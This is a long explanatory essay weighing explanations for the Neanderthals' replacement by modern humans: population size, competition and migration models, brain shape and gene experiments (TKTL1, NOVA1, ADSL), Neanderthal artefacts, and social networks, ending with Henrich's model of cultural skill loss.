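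### Were there more modern humans?

Paul Mellars and Jennifer French tried to measure the difference in southwest France, which has one of the densest records of Stone Age sites in the world. In *Tenfold Population Increase in Western Europe at the Neandertal-to-Modern Human Transition* (2011), they compared Mousterian and Châtelperronian sites with Aurignacian ones by their number, their size, and the density of stone tools and remains of eaten animals in them. All of these measures were higher for the Aurignacian sites, and together they suggested that the population had grown about tenfold. They concluded that numbers alone might have been a critical factor in the replacement.

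Tamara Dogandžić and Shannon McPherron disputed this in *Demography and the demise of Neandertals* (2013), arguing mainly that these measures are poor guides to the number of people. The density of tools in a layer also depends on how quickly sediment built up and how often people made new tools instead of resharpening old ones. Combining several measures makes the problem worse. Multiplying three measures that each rise 2.15 times gives a tenfold increase, but this is valid only if the measures are independent. If people had spent more of each year in the same caves, they would have left larger camps with more tools and more bones, even if the region's population had not grown.

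Mellars and French compared the region before and after the changeover, so even a real tenfold rise would not show that modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals while both were there. The growth could have come after the Neanderthals had gone. The comparison is also uncertain because it counts Châtelperronian sites as Neanderthal, and researchers dispute who made the Châtelperronian tools.

Estimates for larger areas also suggest that modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals, but they vary widely. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) puts the Neanderthals at only a few thousand and modern humans in Eurasia at ten to a hundred times as many. The estimates it collects for modern humans range from effective population sizes of 5,000 to 30,000 up to head counts in the hundreds of thousands, and in some cases millions. The lowest of these overlap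 with published estimates for Neanderthals. Early modern humans had roughly five times the genetic diversity of the Altai Neanderthals, but their diversity mostly reflects the size of their ancestors' population over a very long period, so it doesn't show how many lived in a region such as the Dordogne 42,000 years ago.

### Did the two groups want the same land?

Climate could also explain why the Neanderthal range shrank, and Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, tried to separate its effects from those of competition. They used software that biologists use to predict where a species can live, treating each group's way of life as though it were a species. The software finds places where the climate and terrain are similar to those at known sites. They ran it for three periods: a mild one from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago, a severe cold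 phase until 38,600 years ago, and another mild one until 36,500 years ago.

In their main test, Banks and colleagues identified which areas in the mild period had the conditions Neanderthals had lived in during the preceding cold phase. The suitable area had grown, whereas it should have shrunk if climate had driven the Neanderthals' retreat. Yet the Neanderthal sites of the mild period lay only in Mediterranean regions, while modern humans spread across most of central and southern Europe and into a wider range of climates than before. The researchers concluded that competition had kept Neanderthals out of land where they could otherwise have lived.

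The evidence for this is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The last period has only five Neanderthal sites. According to the text, the cold-phase model predicted their locations better than chance at the usual 5% level, but the paper's table gives probabilities of 6% to 14%, and even those look too low. In the best case, four of the five sites fell inside a predicted zone covering 56.5% of the map. Five randomly placed sites would do at least that well about 28% of the time. The table's 6% is the chance that all five would fall inside.

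The dates are an even bigger problem. Most newer radiocarbon work puts the end of the Neanderthals at about 40,000 years ago, before the last of the three periods began. Unless southern Iberia was an exception, the five sites are probably older than Banks and colleagues thought, and there was no shrunken Neanderthal range to explain. Their method also doesn't model competition. They inferred it by ruling out climate, which does not rule out any other cause.

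Regional differences in how long Neanderthals and Homo sapiens overlapped offer a better clue. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* finds that they coexisted longer where plant growth was high and stable, and where the land could support more small and medium-sized herbivores. Competition for food could explain this pattern, since plentiful game would reduce the pressure. But Neanderthals might have lasted longer in regions with more food even if Homo sapiens had never arrived, so the pattern supports competition without proving it.

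Axel Timmermann, a climate physicist at Pusan National University in South Korea, modeled competition between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). He simulated both populations spreading across a map while temperature, rainfall, vegetation and ice sheets changed. The two groups ate the same food and interbred a little. He could switch off each process to see whether Neanderthals still died out, as ZME Science explains. He found that competition caused their rapid decline. According to the paper's highlights in SelfAwarePatterns' *Maybe we wiped Neanderthals out after all* (2020), interbreeding contributed little and abrupt climate change was not a major cause.

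Timmermann's result partly counts against the view that numbers decided the outcome, although people often cite it in support. He got a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food. Modern humans in his model win the competition because of this advantage, which is fully compatible with the view that Neanderthals were less capable.

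### Replacement without any advantage

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being better at anything. Their simulated Europe has room for a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at first. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another band, usually from within Europe, takes its place. Neither group is more likely to be picked. Every ten steps, on average, a modern human band also arrives from Africa and may fill the vacant place.

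The number of modern human bands then drifts up and down by chance. If it falls to zero, new migrants soon give them another start, but nobody can replace the Neanderthals if their bands die out. Because migration goes in only one direction, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear eventually, even if very few people migrate. The size of Europe's population affects only how long this takes. Doubling the number of bands that Europe can hold makes it take about four times as long, because each migrant band is half as likely to gain a foothold and its descendants take twice as long to spread.

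When the model also allows Neanderthals to move into Africa, Homo sapiens is no longer certain to replace them but is still more likely to do so than to be replaced. If bands on both continents are equally likely to migrate, the larger population sends out more migrants, and each of them enters a smaller population, which is easier to take over. Kolodny and Feldman found that the larger population's chance of replacing the smaller one is greater than its share of the total population.

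Chance processes can be very slow, so they also checked whether the simulated replacement was fast enough. They assumed that the two groups had coexisted for 12,000 years and looked for the conditions under which fewer than 5% of the runs would end within that time. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, this happened only if a band's territory changed hands less often than about once in 500 years, which is a rate of 5% a generation. Recorded rates for traditional societies range from 2% to 30%, though these come from much larger, settled, mostly farming groups. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017), Neanderthals died out within 12,000 years in most of the runs.

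Current dates suggest that the overlap was shorter than 12,000 years. If it lasted 5,000 years, territories would have to change hands at least once every 210 years or so for the model to pass the same test. That rate is still plausible for small bands in a harsh climate.

Kolodny and Feldman call the model a null hypothesis, meaning the simplest account that other explanations have to beat. It does not show that chance caused the replacement. Its main lesson is that the Neanderthals' disappearance isn't, by itself, evidence that modern humans were superior. The result depends on two assumptions. One is that migration ran mostly out of Africa. The other is that both groups could live in the same places and that one band's gain was another's loss. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* calls this second assumption contested, since living hunter-gatherers often avoid competing with their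 neighbours.

The model may well fail a test against archaeological layers. If neither group had an advantage, Neanderthal bands should have taken over modern human territory nearly as often as they lost their own, and some caves should contain Neanderthal layers above modern human ones. Higham and colleagues found little or no sign of this. Kolodny and Feldman address a related objection, that the replacement looks too one-sided to be random, by noting that many of their simulation runs also look one-sided near the end. That answers the objection about overall numbers, but it doesn't explain the shortage of reversals at individual sites. Perhaps few caves preserve enough separate visits to show them.

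### Thousands of simulated Europes

Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana Marín-Arroyo published the most detailed attempt so far to weigh population size against climate, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, in *Science Advances* in November 2026. As RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* describes, they first combined climate simulations with records of animals from archaeological and fossil sites to estimate how much food Europe offered in each millennium from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago. Plant growth fell sharply between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, leaving fewer and more scattered herds.

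They then simulated bands of both groups growing, moving and dying out in this changing landscape. They ran the simulation 15,520 times, varying conditions such as how numerous modern humans became and how far Neanderthals moved.

In simulations where only the environment changed, the Neanderthals' range shrank towards the west and south, but they rarely died out. They went extinct in only 2% of the runs where modern humans stayed few, according to Rueda's *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales* (2026). Their chances of survival fell steeply once modern humans became numerous and spread into Neanderthal territory. Most of the simulated extinctions happened between 48,000 and 39,000 years ago, which agrees well with the archaeological dates.

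Rueda reports that modern humans reached densities up to 25% higher than the Neanderthals', mainly in central and eastern Europe. That is far below the tenfold rise reported by Mellars and French. If Rueda's model is sound, modern humans did not need a huge majority, and the case for numbers does not depend on Mellars and French's disputed figures. According to Кадук (2026), in *Почему исчезли неандертальцы*, Rueda's team thinks modern humans may have had an advantage only in numbers, not in intelligence or technology.

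The proposed mechanism also helps to explain the timing. Neanderthals had lived through many earlier cold phases, and after each one the survivors could spread back into empty land. Once modern humans occupied that land, such losses became permanent. Contact between Neanderthal bands also affected their survival. Extinction occurred in 16% of simulation runs when bands ranged widely, and much more often when they did not. This is consistent with *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2026), which found that the areas best suited to Neanderthals were less well connected than those that suited modern humans.

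Accounts of the study seem to conflict over one figure. Rueda reports that Neanderthals survived in 98% of the runs with few modern humans. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction*, a post on Anthropology.net, reports that 12,982 of the runs fell on one branch of a diagram that sorts the outcomes, and that Neanderthals died out in 98.2% of those. Both are right if that branch contains the runs with many modern humans. If it contains the runs with few, the post reports survival as extinction by mistake, which is plausible because the two percentages are nearly identical. Neanderthals died out in at least 82% of all the runs if the post is right, and survived in at least 82% if it made that mistake.

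The conflict remains unresolved, but it has a limited effect on the argument. The share of all runs that end in extinction depends on how many runs the team devoted to each set of conditions, so it doesn't measure how likely extinction was in the real Ice Age. Comparing runs with few and many modern humans is more informative. According to both the post and Rueda, climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless modern human numbers grew large.

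### What would count against this view

A simulation can show that a cause would have been sufficient for extinction if the model's assumptions were true. Researchers can also switch off one process at a time to find out which matters most within the model, but this does not establish that the process operated 42,000 years ago. Kolodny and Feldman got extinction without giving modern humans any advantage, Timmermann had to give them a considerable one, and other researchers got it with no modern humans in the model. All of them knew in advance that the Neanderthals had died out and roughly when, and many of their settings, such as birth rates and band size, are uncertain enough that different causes can produce extinction at the same date. Evidence that the modellers did not build into their models is therefore a better test.

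Diet is one such test. If bones from hunting camps and the chemistry of human remains showed that the two groups ate mainly different foods, *a* would be low, and modern humans would have needed an enormous majority to starve the Neanderthals out. Good evidence that modern humans were still scarce when Neanderthals vanished would weaken the case even more. The early groups at Bacho Kiro and Ranis may have been scarce in this way, since they left no visible genetic trace.

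Competition with modern humans also doesn't easily explain why Neanderthals left some regions before anyone else arrived. When the Mousterian ended in Cantabria, modern humans had barely reached Bulgaria and Germany, so modern humans could hardly have stopped Neanderthals in France from resettling the area.

The DNA of late Neanderthals from Belgium and France raises a similar difficulty. If modern humans had been slowly crowding them out, their groups should have become smaller and more isolated, with more children born to close relatives. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports that geneticists found almost no inbreeding among 27 individuals who lived between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. Benjamin Peter, one of the geneticists, said that this population "does not seem to be dying out". The older individuals probably lived before modern humans came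 near. As for the youngest, either the pressure had not yet reached them or their population disappeared too quickly for its decline to show in their genomes.

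## The case for better thinking

Better thinking is one possible reason the same land might have fed more modern humans than Neanderthals. People who plan further ahead can set snares in places they will return to, dry meat in autumn to eat in spring, and work out where herds will cross a river. The advantage needn't have been large. Replacement required only a small difference in population growth, and slightly better planning could plausibly have produced it by saving enough infants from hunger.

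In Live Science, the archaeologist April Nowell suggests that thinking faster and processing language more easily may have helped modern humans hunt and forage. The evidence for such an advantage comes from skulls and a few genes, while most of the evidence against it comes from things Neanderthals made.

### Brains of the same size but a different shape

Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, with an average of 1,415 ml in 25 adults, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Anyone who argues for a difference in ability therefore has to show that the brain was organised differently. Brains don't fossilise, so researchers study *endocasts*, which are models of the space inside a skull. A Neanderthal endocast is longer and lower than a living person's, which is nearly round.

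Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared endocasts of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils with those of 89 present-day people in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018). The earliest fossils, about 300,000 years old, already had brains of modern size, but the round shape of present-day brains evolved gradually. In infants, this shape develops shortly before and after birth, when the brain is growing fast and forming its basic wiring. Neubauer and his colleagues therefore think that the wiring also changed long after brains had reached their present size.

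Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) dates the appearance of the modern brain shape to between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The range is wide because the sample has four skulls from 120,000 to 115,000 years ago and then none until 36,000 years ago. Modern humans may have had fully round brains when they spread out of Africa some 50,000 years ago. But the last of the change may also have come after the Neanderthals died out, too late to have contributed to their replacement.

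A rounder brain doesn't necessarily think better, either. Neubauer himself writes in *The evolution of modern human brain organization* that endocasts are "mute about internal brain organization". Many writers attribute the modern advantage to the frontal lobes, which people use to plan and control impulses. Bruner (2017) objects in *Language, Paleoneurology, and the Fronto-Parietal System* that fossils have so far provided no evidence of change in the frontal lobes. Their folds follow a similar pattern in all human species of the past two million years.

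In *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, Gunz, Tilot and colleagues (2019) linked certain fragments of Neanderthal DNA in living people to slightly less rounded brains. *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain* reports that people with more Neanderthal variants have more Neanderthal-like skulls, and that their visual cortex differs too. The difference in shape is therefore partly genetic and involves the brain as well as the bone, but these findings don't show that it affects how well people think.

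*New insights into differences in brain organization* (Pearce, Stringer and Dunbar, 2013) argues that Neanderthals had less brain tissue than we do for tasks other than vision and body control, including keeping track of other people. Their larger eye sockets suggest larger eyes and more brain tissue for vision, and their heavier bodies took more tissue to control, but their brains were no larger than ours overall. Eiluned Pearce told National Geographic that Neanderthals may have had smaller social networks as a result.

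Some researchers quoted there wondered whether this was "paleo-phrenology", after the old belief that bumps on the skull reveal character. The calculation depends on two estimates from comparisons with other primates, and an error in either carries over in full to the remainder. Even if the remainder is right, nobody knows how much social ability a given volume of Neanderthal brain provided.

*Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* has the same weakness. In its computer reconstructions, early modern humans have a smaller visual region at the back of the cerebrum and a larger cerebellum than Neanderthals. Among living people, those with a larger cerebellum for their brain size tend to do better on tests of attention, language and working memory. But a correlation within a group need not explain a difference between groups. For example, brain size correlates weakly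 with test scores among men and among women, but the two sexes have about the same average intelligence even though men have larger brains on average.

The psychologist Frederick Coolidge and the archaeologist Thomas Wynn argue that a genetic change increased *working memory* in modern humans. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and use it while ignoring distractions, as when someone adds up prices during a conversation. They think Neanderthals, like master craftsmen, became excellent toolmakers and hunters through long practice, but were less able than modern humans to invent a new plan when a familiar one failed.

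If Coolidge and Wynn are right, modern humans should have used traps much more than Neanderthals did. A trap works while its owner is elsewhere, so people who use traps have to plan around something they can't see. This prediction is hard to test because cord and wood nearly always rot, and clear signs of trapping are rare at early modern human sites as well as Neanderthal ones.

### Three genes

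If modern humans inherited better brains, the cause should lie in the DNA that distinguishes them from Neanderthals. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* reports slightly fewer than 100 protein changes that all or nearly all living people share and archaic humans lacked. About 30,000 other changes are in DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Researchers have tested a few of the protein changes in cells and animals.

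The most striking result concerns TKTL1, a protein that differs by a single amino acid. Neanderthals had lysine where nearly all living people have arginine. Anneline Pinson and colleagues compared the two versions in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans* (2022) by making the developing brains of mice and ferrets produce extra amounts of one or the other. Only the modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, stem cells that produce many neurons in the cortex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions to study claiming that a single genomic change led to increased* (2022), the neuroscientist Víctor Borrell adds that the number of neurons in the outer cortex also rose and the ferrets' brains folded differently.

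When Pinson's team disabled the gene in brain tissue from human fetuses, the number of these stem cells fell. It also fell when they put the Neanderthal version into *organoids*, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Since the gene is especially active in the fetal frontal lobe, the team concluded that modern humans produced more neurons there than Neanderthals did.

But some living people also have the Neanderthal version, as Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023) pointed out in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*. They disputed that the change could account for differences between brains. Pinson, Maricic and colleagues (2023) replied in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"* that whether the change affects the adult brain is "another question".

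Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) examined that question in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*. They found 62 carriers among some 450,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the 16 male carriers had only the archaic version. Five carriers had brain scans, and their frontal lobe measurements were mostly in the middle half of the range for comparable people. Four of the nine male carriers whose education the team compared had degrees.

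With so few people, even a fairly large effect could go unnoticed. The average of five people can differ from the true average by about 0.9 standard deviations by chance, or 13 points on an IQ scale. Four of the nine men had degrees, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 79%. Molz and colleagues claim only that they found no sign of extreme effects.

*The genetic changes that shaped Neandertals, Denisovans, and modern humans* (Zeberg, Jakobsson and Pääbo, 2024) reports that the older version of TKTL1 has a frequency of about 32% among the Khoe-San, a diverse group of indigenous peoples in southern Africa. At that frequency, about a third of Khoe-San men and a tenth of Khoe-San women have only the older version. People clearly don't need the newer version for language, art or any other ability that supposedly set modern humans apart.

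NOVA1, a protein that nerve cells use to edit the RNA copies of other genes, also differs by one amino acid between Neanderthals and nearly everyone alive today. In 2021 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues put the archaic version into human stem cells and grew them into organoids. According to *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models*, these were smaller and rougher than ordinary organoids, their cells multiplied more slowly, and 277 genes differed in activity.

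Critics suspected that the editing method had caused the differences. Researchers edit a gene by cutting the DNA, and the cell sometimes loses a piece while repairing the cut. *Comment on "Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids"* (2021) reports that Trujillo's cell lines had such a deletion in one of their two copies of the gene. *Response to Comment on "Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1"* (Herai, Szeto and colleagues, 2021) replies that the critics relied only on computer analysis and that laboratory tests did not confirm most of the alterations.

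A later experiment supports the critics. *Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust* (2023) describes repeating the work with a more precise editing method. The original method left 69% of the cell lines with an abnormal number of copies of the gene, compared with 3% for the new one. In the repeat, organoids with the archaic version grew to the same size and shape as those with the modern version. That leaves little reason to trust the differences in size and shape reported originally, although the repeat didn't test whether the neurons behave differently.

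In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (2025), Tajima, Vargas and colleagues gave mice the modern human version of the NOVA1 protein instead. The protein attached to RNA as before, but the RNA of some genes was spliced differently. These genes included four of the 22 that researchers associate with animal calls, compared with about one expected by chance. When separated from their mothers, pups with the human version called about as often as ordinary pups, but with a different mix of pitches. Courting males with the human version varied the pitch of their highest calls more than ordinary males did.

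Tajima and colleagues suggest that the change may have contributed to spoken language. The mouse experiments support this only weakly. Mothers did not respond differently to recordings of the altered pups, and the altered mice did no better on a test of spatial working memory. Mouse calls are also largely inborn, whereas children have to learn to speak. Molz and colleagues point out that any link to human speech remains speculative until someone examines people who carry the older version, which Tajima's team found in only six of 650,058 human sequences.

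The third gene, ADSL, codes for an enzyme that cells use to make purines, building blocks of DNA. A change in one amino acid makes the enzyme less stable in modern humans. In *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*, Ju, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave mice a human-like version of the enzyme and housed them with ordinary littermates. When the mice could drink for only three hours a night, the altered females made 1.8 times as many of the first five visits to the water as ordinary females. When only one of the four corners of the cage had water, they made 2.8 times as many of the first 20 visits. Males showed no difference.

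The altered females seem to have competed better for something scarce, since they were not stronger, faster or generally dominant. Human data in the same paper do not suggest that modern humans had the same advantage over Neanderthals, and if anything they suggest the opposite. A second genetic change, which nearly everyone now carries, reduces the amount of the enzyme further. Less enzyme activity raises the level of a substance called S-Ado in the fluid around the brain, and genetic variants that raise S-Ado tend to go with slightly lower intelligence scores, though the correlation is weak (−0.13). Ju and colleagues warn against applying the water test directly to human behaviour, and they doubt that today's intelligence tests measure whatever was useful in prehistory.

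### From a dish or a mouse to a person

Experiments like these can show that a genetic change has an effect and which cells or chemicals it affects, but not how an adult human would think. An organoid resembles a brain at an early stage of development and has no experiences or learning. Zeberg and colleagues note that later development may compensate for early differences. In a mouse, the human variant acts alongside mouse genes, which may alter what it does. Live Science reports that modern humans have more neurons than Neanderthals in regions important for higher thinking, but nobody has counted the neurons in a Neanderthal brain.

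The genes show signs of having been useful. Ju and colleagues estimate a selection coefficient of up to 0.0018 for the variants that reduce ADSL, and Tajima and colleagues estimate 0.0008 for the change in NOVA1. A coefficient of 0.0018 means roughly that carriers left 0.18% more offspring each generation. Replacing the Neanderthals over 7,000 years required an advantage of about 3.7% a generation. One advantage of 0.18% is far too small to explain that, though dozens together might. The estimates also describe competition among modern humans rather than with Neanderthals, and the variants may have helped in ways that had nothing to do with thinking.

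Zeberg and colleagues favour the view that a combination of many genetic changes, rather than any single gene, makes a person modern. They looked for the older versions of 113 modern variants thought to be nearly universal, and found 42 of them in a sample of just 25 Khoe-San and 25 Ayta, an indigenous people of the Philippines. Some late Neanderthals also had the modern version of KNL1, a gene involved in cell division in the developing brain. The view is plausible but much harder to test than a single-gene explanation, because no living person has the full set of Neanderthal variants.

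### What Neanderthals made

In their 2014 review *Neandertal Demise*, the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks examined the abilities that Neanderthals supposedly lacked. They concluded that the archaeological record doesn't show that modern humans were clearly superior. In their view, researchers had often unfairly compared Neanderthals with the modern humans who lived in Europe after them instead of those who lived in Africa at the same time.

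Some Neanderthal work required a lot of planning. About 176,000 years ago, people broke off some 400 pieces of stalagmite and arranged many of them in rings in Bruniquel Cave in southern France. They worked more than 300 metres from the entrance, so they needed artificial light. Neanderthals are the only humans known to have lived in Europe at that time. Nobody knows what the rings were for, but it is very unlikely that one person built them on impulse.

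Neanderthals also glued stone tools with birch tar, which they got by heating bark. Archaeologists long took this as proof of complex planning because they assumed that the bark had to be heated without air. In 2019 experimenters showed that tar also collects on a stone beside burning bark. The chemistry of two pieces of tar from Königsaue in Germany later suggested that their makers had used the harder method, heating the bark underground. A fragment of twisted cord from Abri du Maras in France, between 41,000 and 52,000 years old, is more impressive, though it is only about six millimetres long. Its maker twisted fibres into strands and then twisted three strands together in the opposite direction. Such a small fragment doesn't show how common cord was.

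Fire-making may be much older. In December 2025 researchers reported baked clay, heat-shattered hand axes and two pieces of iron pyrite from Barnham in eastern England, more than 400,000 years old. Striking pyrite with flint makes sparks, and pyrite is rare in the area, so people probably brought it there to light fires. They may have been early Neanderthals, but the site has no human bones. The identification rests partly on a skull of similar age from Swanscombe, near London, and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* treats that skull's place among the Neanderthals as uncertain. One site also doesn't show that all Neanderthals could make fire 350,000 years later.

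João Zilhão argues that Neanderthals also used symbols. One of his examples is a shell from Cueva Antón coloured with orange pigment. If the late date for that cave is right, whoever coloured the shell could have copied modern humans. Copying can't explain the pierced and pigment-stained shells that his team reported from Cueva de los Aviones, on the Murcian coast, and dated to about 115,000 years ago. Sceptics can still question whether people pierced those shells or collected ones that already had holes.

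Cave paintings would be harder to dismiss. In 2018 Zilhão, Dirk Hoffmann and their colleagues dated mineral crusts over red paint in three Spanish caves to more than 64,000 years ago, about 20,000 years before modern humans are known to have arrived. Critics replied that water can wash uranium out of a thin crust but leave the thorium behind, which makes the crust look older than it is. They also questioned whether every dated crust had formed on top of the paint. Until other laboratories get the same ages with independent methods, the paintings are weaker evidence than the rings at Bruniquel, whose age and human origin few people dispute.

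### What behaviour and survival can show

An object shows only some of what its maker could do. The cord proves that at least one Neanderthal could make cord, but the lack of Neanderthal sewing needles doesn't prove that no Neanderthal could have invented them. Small populations leave fewer objects for archaeologists to find, and they may also invent less and lose more of what they invent, even if their members are as clever as anyone elsewhere. Modern humans had brains of present-day size for over 200,000 years before anyone painted the caves of France, so a lack of paintings doesn't prove a lack of ability.

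The finds are strong evidence against the old picture of Neanderthals as dim brutes, but they do little to rule out a slight mental disadvantage. Showing that Neanderthals could plan and make ornaments doesn't show that they did so as easily as modern humans. A difference large enough to affect how many children survived could be much too small to detect from a ring of stalagmites.

Survival alone doesn't show that modern humans were cleverer. People often infer their cleverness from their survival and then use it to explain that survival, which is circular. Kolodny and Feldman's model produced the same outcome with no difference between the groups. The early modern humans of Bacho Kiro and Ranis also left no detectable descendants, though as far as anyone knows they were as intelligent as the people who later settled Europe for good.

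Genetic studies of far more people could narrow the possibilities. If thousands of carriers of the older variants, in many combinations, thought and learned just like everyone else, there would be little genetic reason left to believe that modern humans had a mental advantage. Archaeologists would need sites where Neanderthals and modern humans lived in similar numbers and conditions, before either could have learned from the other. The Near East is promising because both groups lived there. If modern humans at one such site regularly trapped small game or stored food for the winter, and Neanderthals in the same hills never did, the difference could be local custom. If the same contrast appeared in several regions over thousands of years, a difference in thinking would be the best explanation.

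## The case for wider social networks and accumulated skill

Some archaeologists think modern humans' advantage lay in the ties between bands, since equally clever people can live very differently if some have more neighbours to learn from. If these archaeologists are right, a Neanderthal baby raised in a modern human camp would have grown up as capable as anyone there. A band with many allies could move in with relatives when the reindeer didn't come. Its young adults could find partners who were not their cousins, and a better way of sewing a hood could spread to other valleys before its inventor died.

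Inventions that spread can also accumulate. *Cumulative culture* means skills and knowledge that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Kayak builders, for example, copy existing boats, and the few who improve the design leave a better boat for others to copy. This process can explain the replacement only if modern human bands had more contact with each other than Neanderthal bands did, and if the extra contact helped them make a better living.

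### How far stone and shells travelled

Flint from different outcrops varies in colour, grain and microscopic fossils, so archaeologists can often trace a tool to its source. Neanderthals typically moved within about 50 kilometres of their sites and got most of their stone from even closer, according to Herrero-Alonso, Maíllo-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Neanderthal mobility over very long distances*.

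Records of hunter-gatherers suggest that a band of 25 to 50 people uses a territory of about 2,500 km² in a year, according to *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?* (St-Cyr-Leroux, 2026). A square of that area is 50 kilometres on each side, so Neanderthals could have collected most of their stone within their own territory, without meeting a neighbour. Stone from 250 kilometres away would have crossed about five such territories.

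Some Neanderthal stone did travel that far. Excavators found 89,330 pieces of worked stone at Champ Grand in the Loire valley, and more than 99% came from nearby. *Circulations sur plusieurs centaines de kilomètres durant le Paléolithique moyen* (Slimak and Giraud, 2007) reports that the other 568 pieces included flint from as far as 240 kilometres north and 180 kilometres south. At El Castillo cave in northern Spain, one variety of flint came from more than 250 kilometres away. Herrero-Alonso and colleagues think the Neanderthals there belonged to a social territory more than 600 kilometres long.

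Modern humans moved some things farther than Neanderthals did. More than 40,000 years ago, people at Kostenki in southern Russia had pierced shells that probably came from the Black Sea, about 500 kilometres away. But the contrast is not always clear. Later modern humans near Champ Grand used the same northern flints as the Neanderthals before them, and Slimak and Giraud conclude that the Neanderthals' stone came from areas as large as those known from modern human sites.

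The difference may therefore lie in how often objects travelled far. Even this frequency is hard to interpret, because one person can carry a stone 250 kilometres. Many of the pieces from distant sources at Champ Grand were thick scrapers that could also supply fresh flakes, which would have made them useful to a traveller. Shell ornaments are less useful on a journey, so gifts or exchange explain them more naturally, though people can also bring shells home from the coast.

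### Finding partners outside the band

DNA gives a better idea of who had children with whom. Sikora, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues analysed the genomes of four modern humans who lived at Sunghir in Russia about 34,000 years ago (*Ancient genomes show social and reproductive behavior of early Upper Paleolithic foragers*, 2017). Two were children buried head to head in one grave, with ivory beads and spears. The third was an adult whose thigh bone, hollowed out and filled with red ochre, lay beside one of the children. The fourth was a man buried in a separate grave.

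No two of the four were as closely related as first cousins. Yet the population was small, with an effective size of roughly 200 to 500, depending on the method. If people had chosen partners only from their own band, their children would soon have had closely related parents. The genomes showed no sign of such inbreeding. Sikora and colleagues infer that the people of Sunghir belonged to a wider network of bands that exchanged partners. Living hunter-gatherers do the same. Parents, children and siblings make up less than a tenth of a typical band.

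The team contrasted Sunghir with a Neanderthal from the Altai whose parents were close relatives, but warned that this individual might be an outlier. Geneticists later found almost no inbreeding among late Neanderthals from Belgium and France, which supports the warning. Sunghir is also about 6,000 years younger than the last Neanderthals, so it doesn't show how modern humans lived when the two groups overlapped.

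### Which regions were within reach of each other

Burke and colleagues used the same kind of habitat model as Banks and colleagues to map the best land for each group during the cold and mild phases between 60,000 and 35,000 years ago. They then looked for "core" regions, which were large and productive enough to support a stable population and within reach of other such regions.

Neanderthals and modern humans both had good habitat throughout, so the team doubts that climate alone caused the Neanderthals' extinction. Their ranges overlapped, but they preferred slightly different land, which would have reduced competition. The team suggests that competition may not have been the main cause either. The overlap reached the core regions mainly in western Europe, where modern humans may have done the most harm.

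The links between regions differed more. Neanderthal habitat formed a western and an eastern block, with weak connections in central and eastern Europe and stronger ones in Iberia. A band in trouble there could have learned where the herds had gone or asked to use a neighbour's land. "These networks act as a safety net," Ariane Burke told St-Cyr-Leroux. She adds that Neanderthals also had networks, but weaker ones.

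These maps show where contact would have been easy, but they don't show that people met. The reasoning may also be circular, because the predictions for modern humans are based on where they left sites. A population that succeeded for any reason would have left sites in many places, which would make its habitat look well connected.

### How a large pool of learners keeps a skill alive

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known argument that contact improves skills. He was trying to explain why Tasmanians had such simple tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools, but these disappear from the record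 about 3,500 years ago. Henrich suggested that isolation had left the islanders with too few people to learn from.

His model follows one skill, such as making nets, in a pool of *N* learners. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, and the most common shortfall is α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. β measures how widely the results vary. Occasionally a learner surpasses the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake.

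To get the change in average skill, start with the best person in the pool, who on average is β ln *N* above the mean. A larger pool therefore has a better person to copy. The most common result of copying is α below that person. The mean result is slightly better than the most common one, by βε, because a few very good copies pull it up. Here ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Together these give the change in average skill per generation:

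Δ*z* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Skill improves when the number of learners, *N*, is greater than e^(α/β − ε) and declines when it is smaller. If β is 1 and α is 7, the threshold is about 616 learners. A pool of 1,000 then gains 0.48 units of skill per generation, while an isolated group of 100 loses 1.82.

Ten bands with 100 learners each would all gradually lose the skill if they never met, but the same 1,000 people would improve it if everyone could learn from everyone else, even though nobody had become cleverer.

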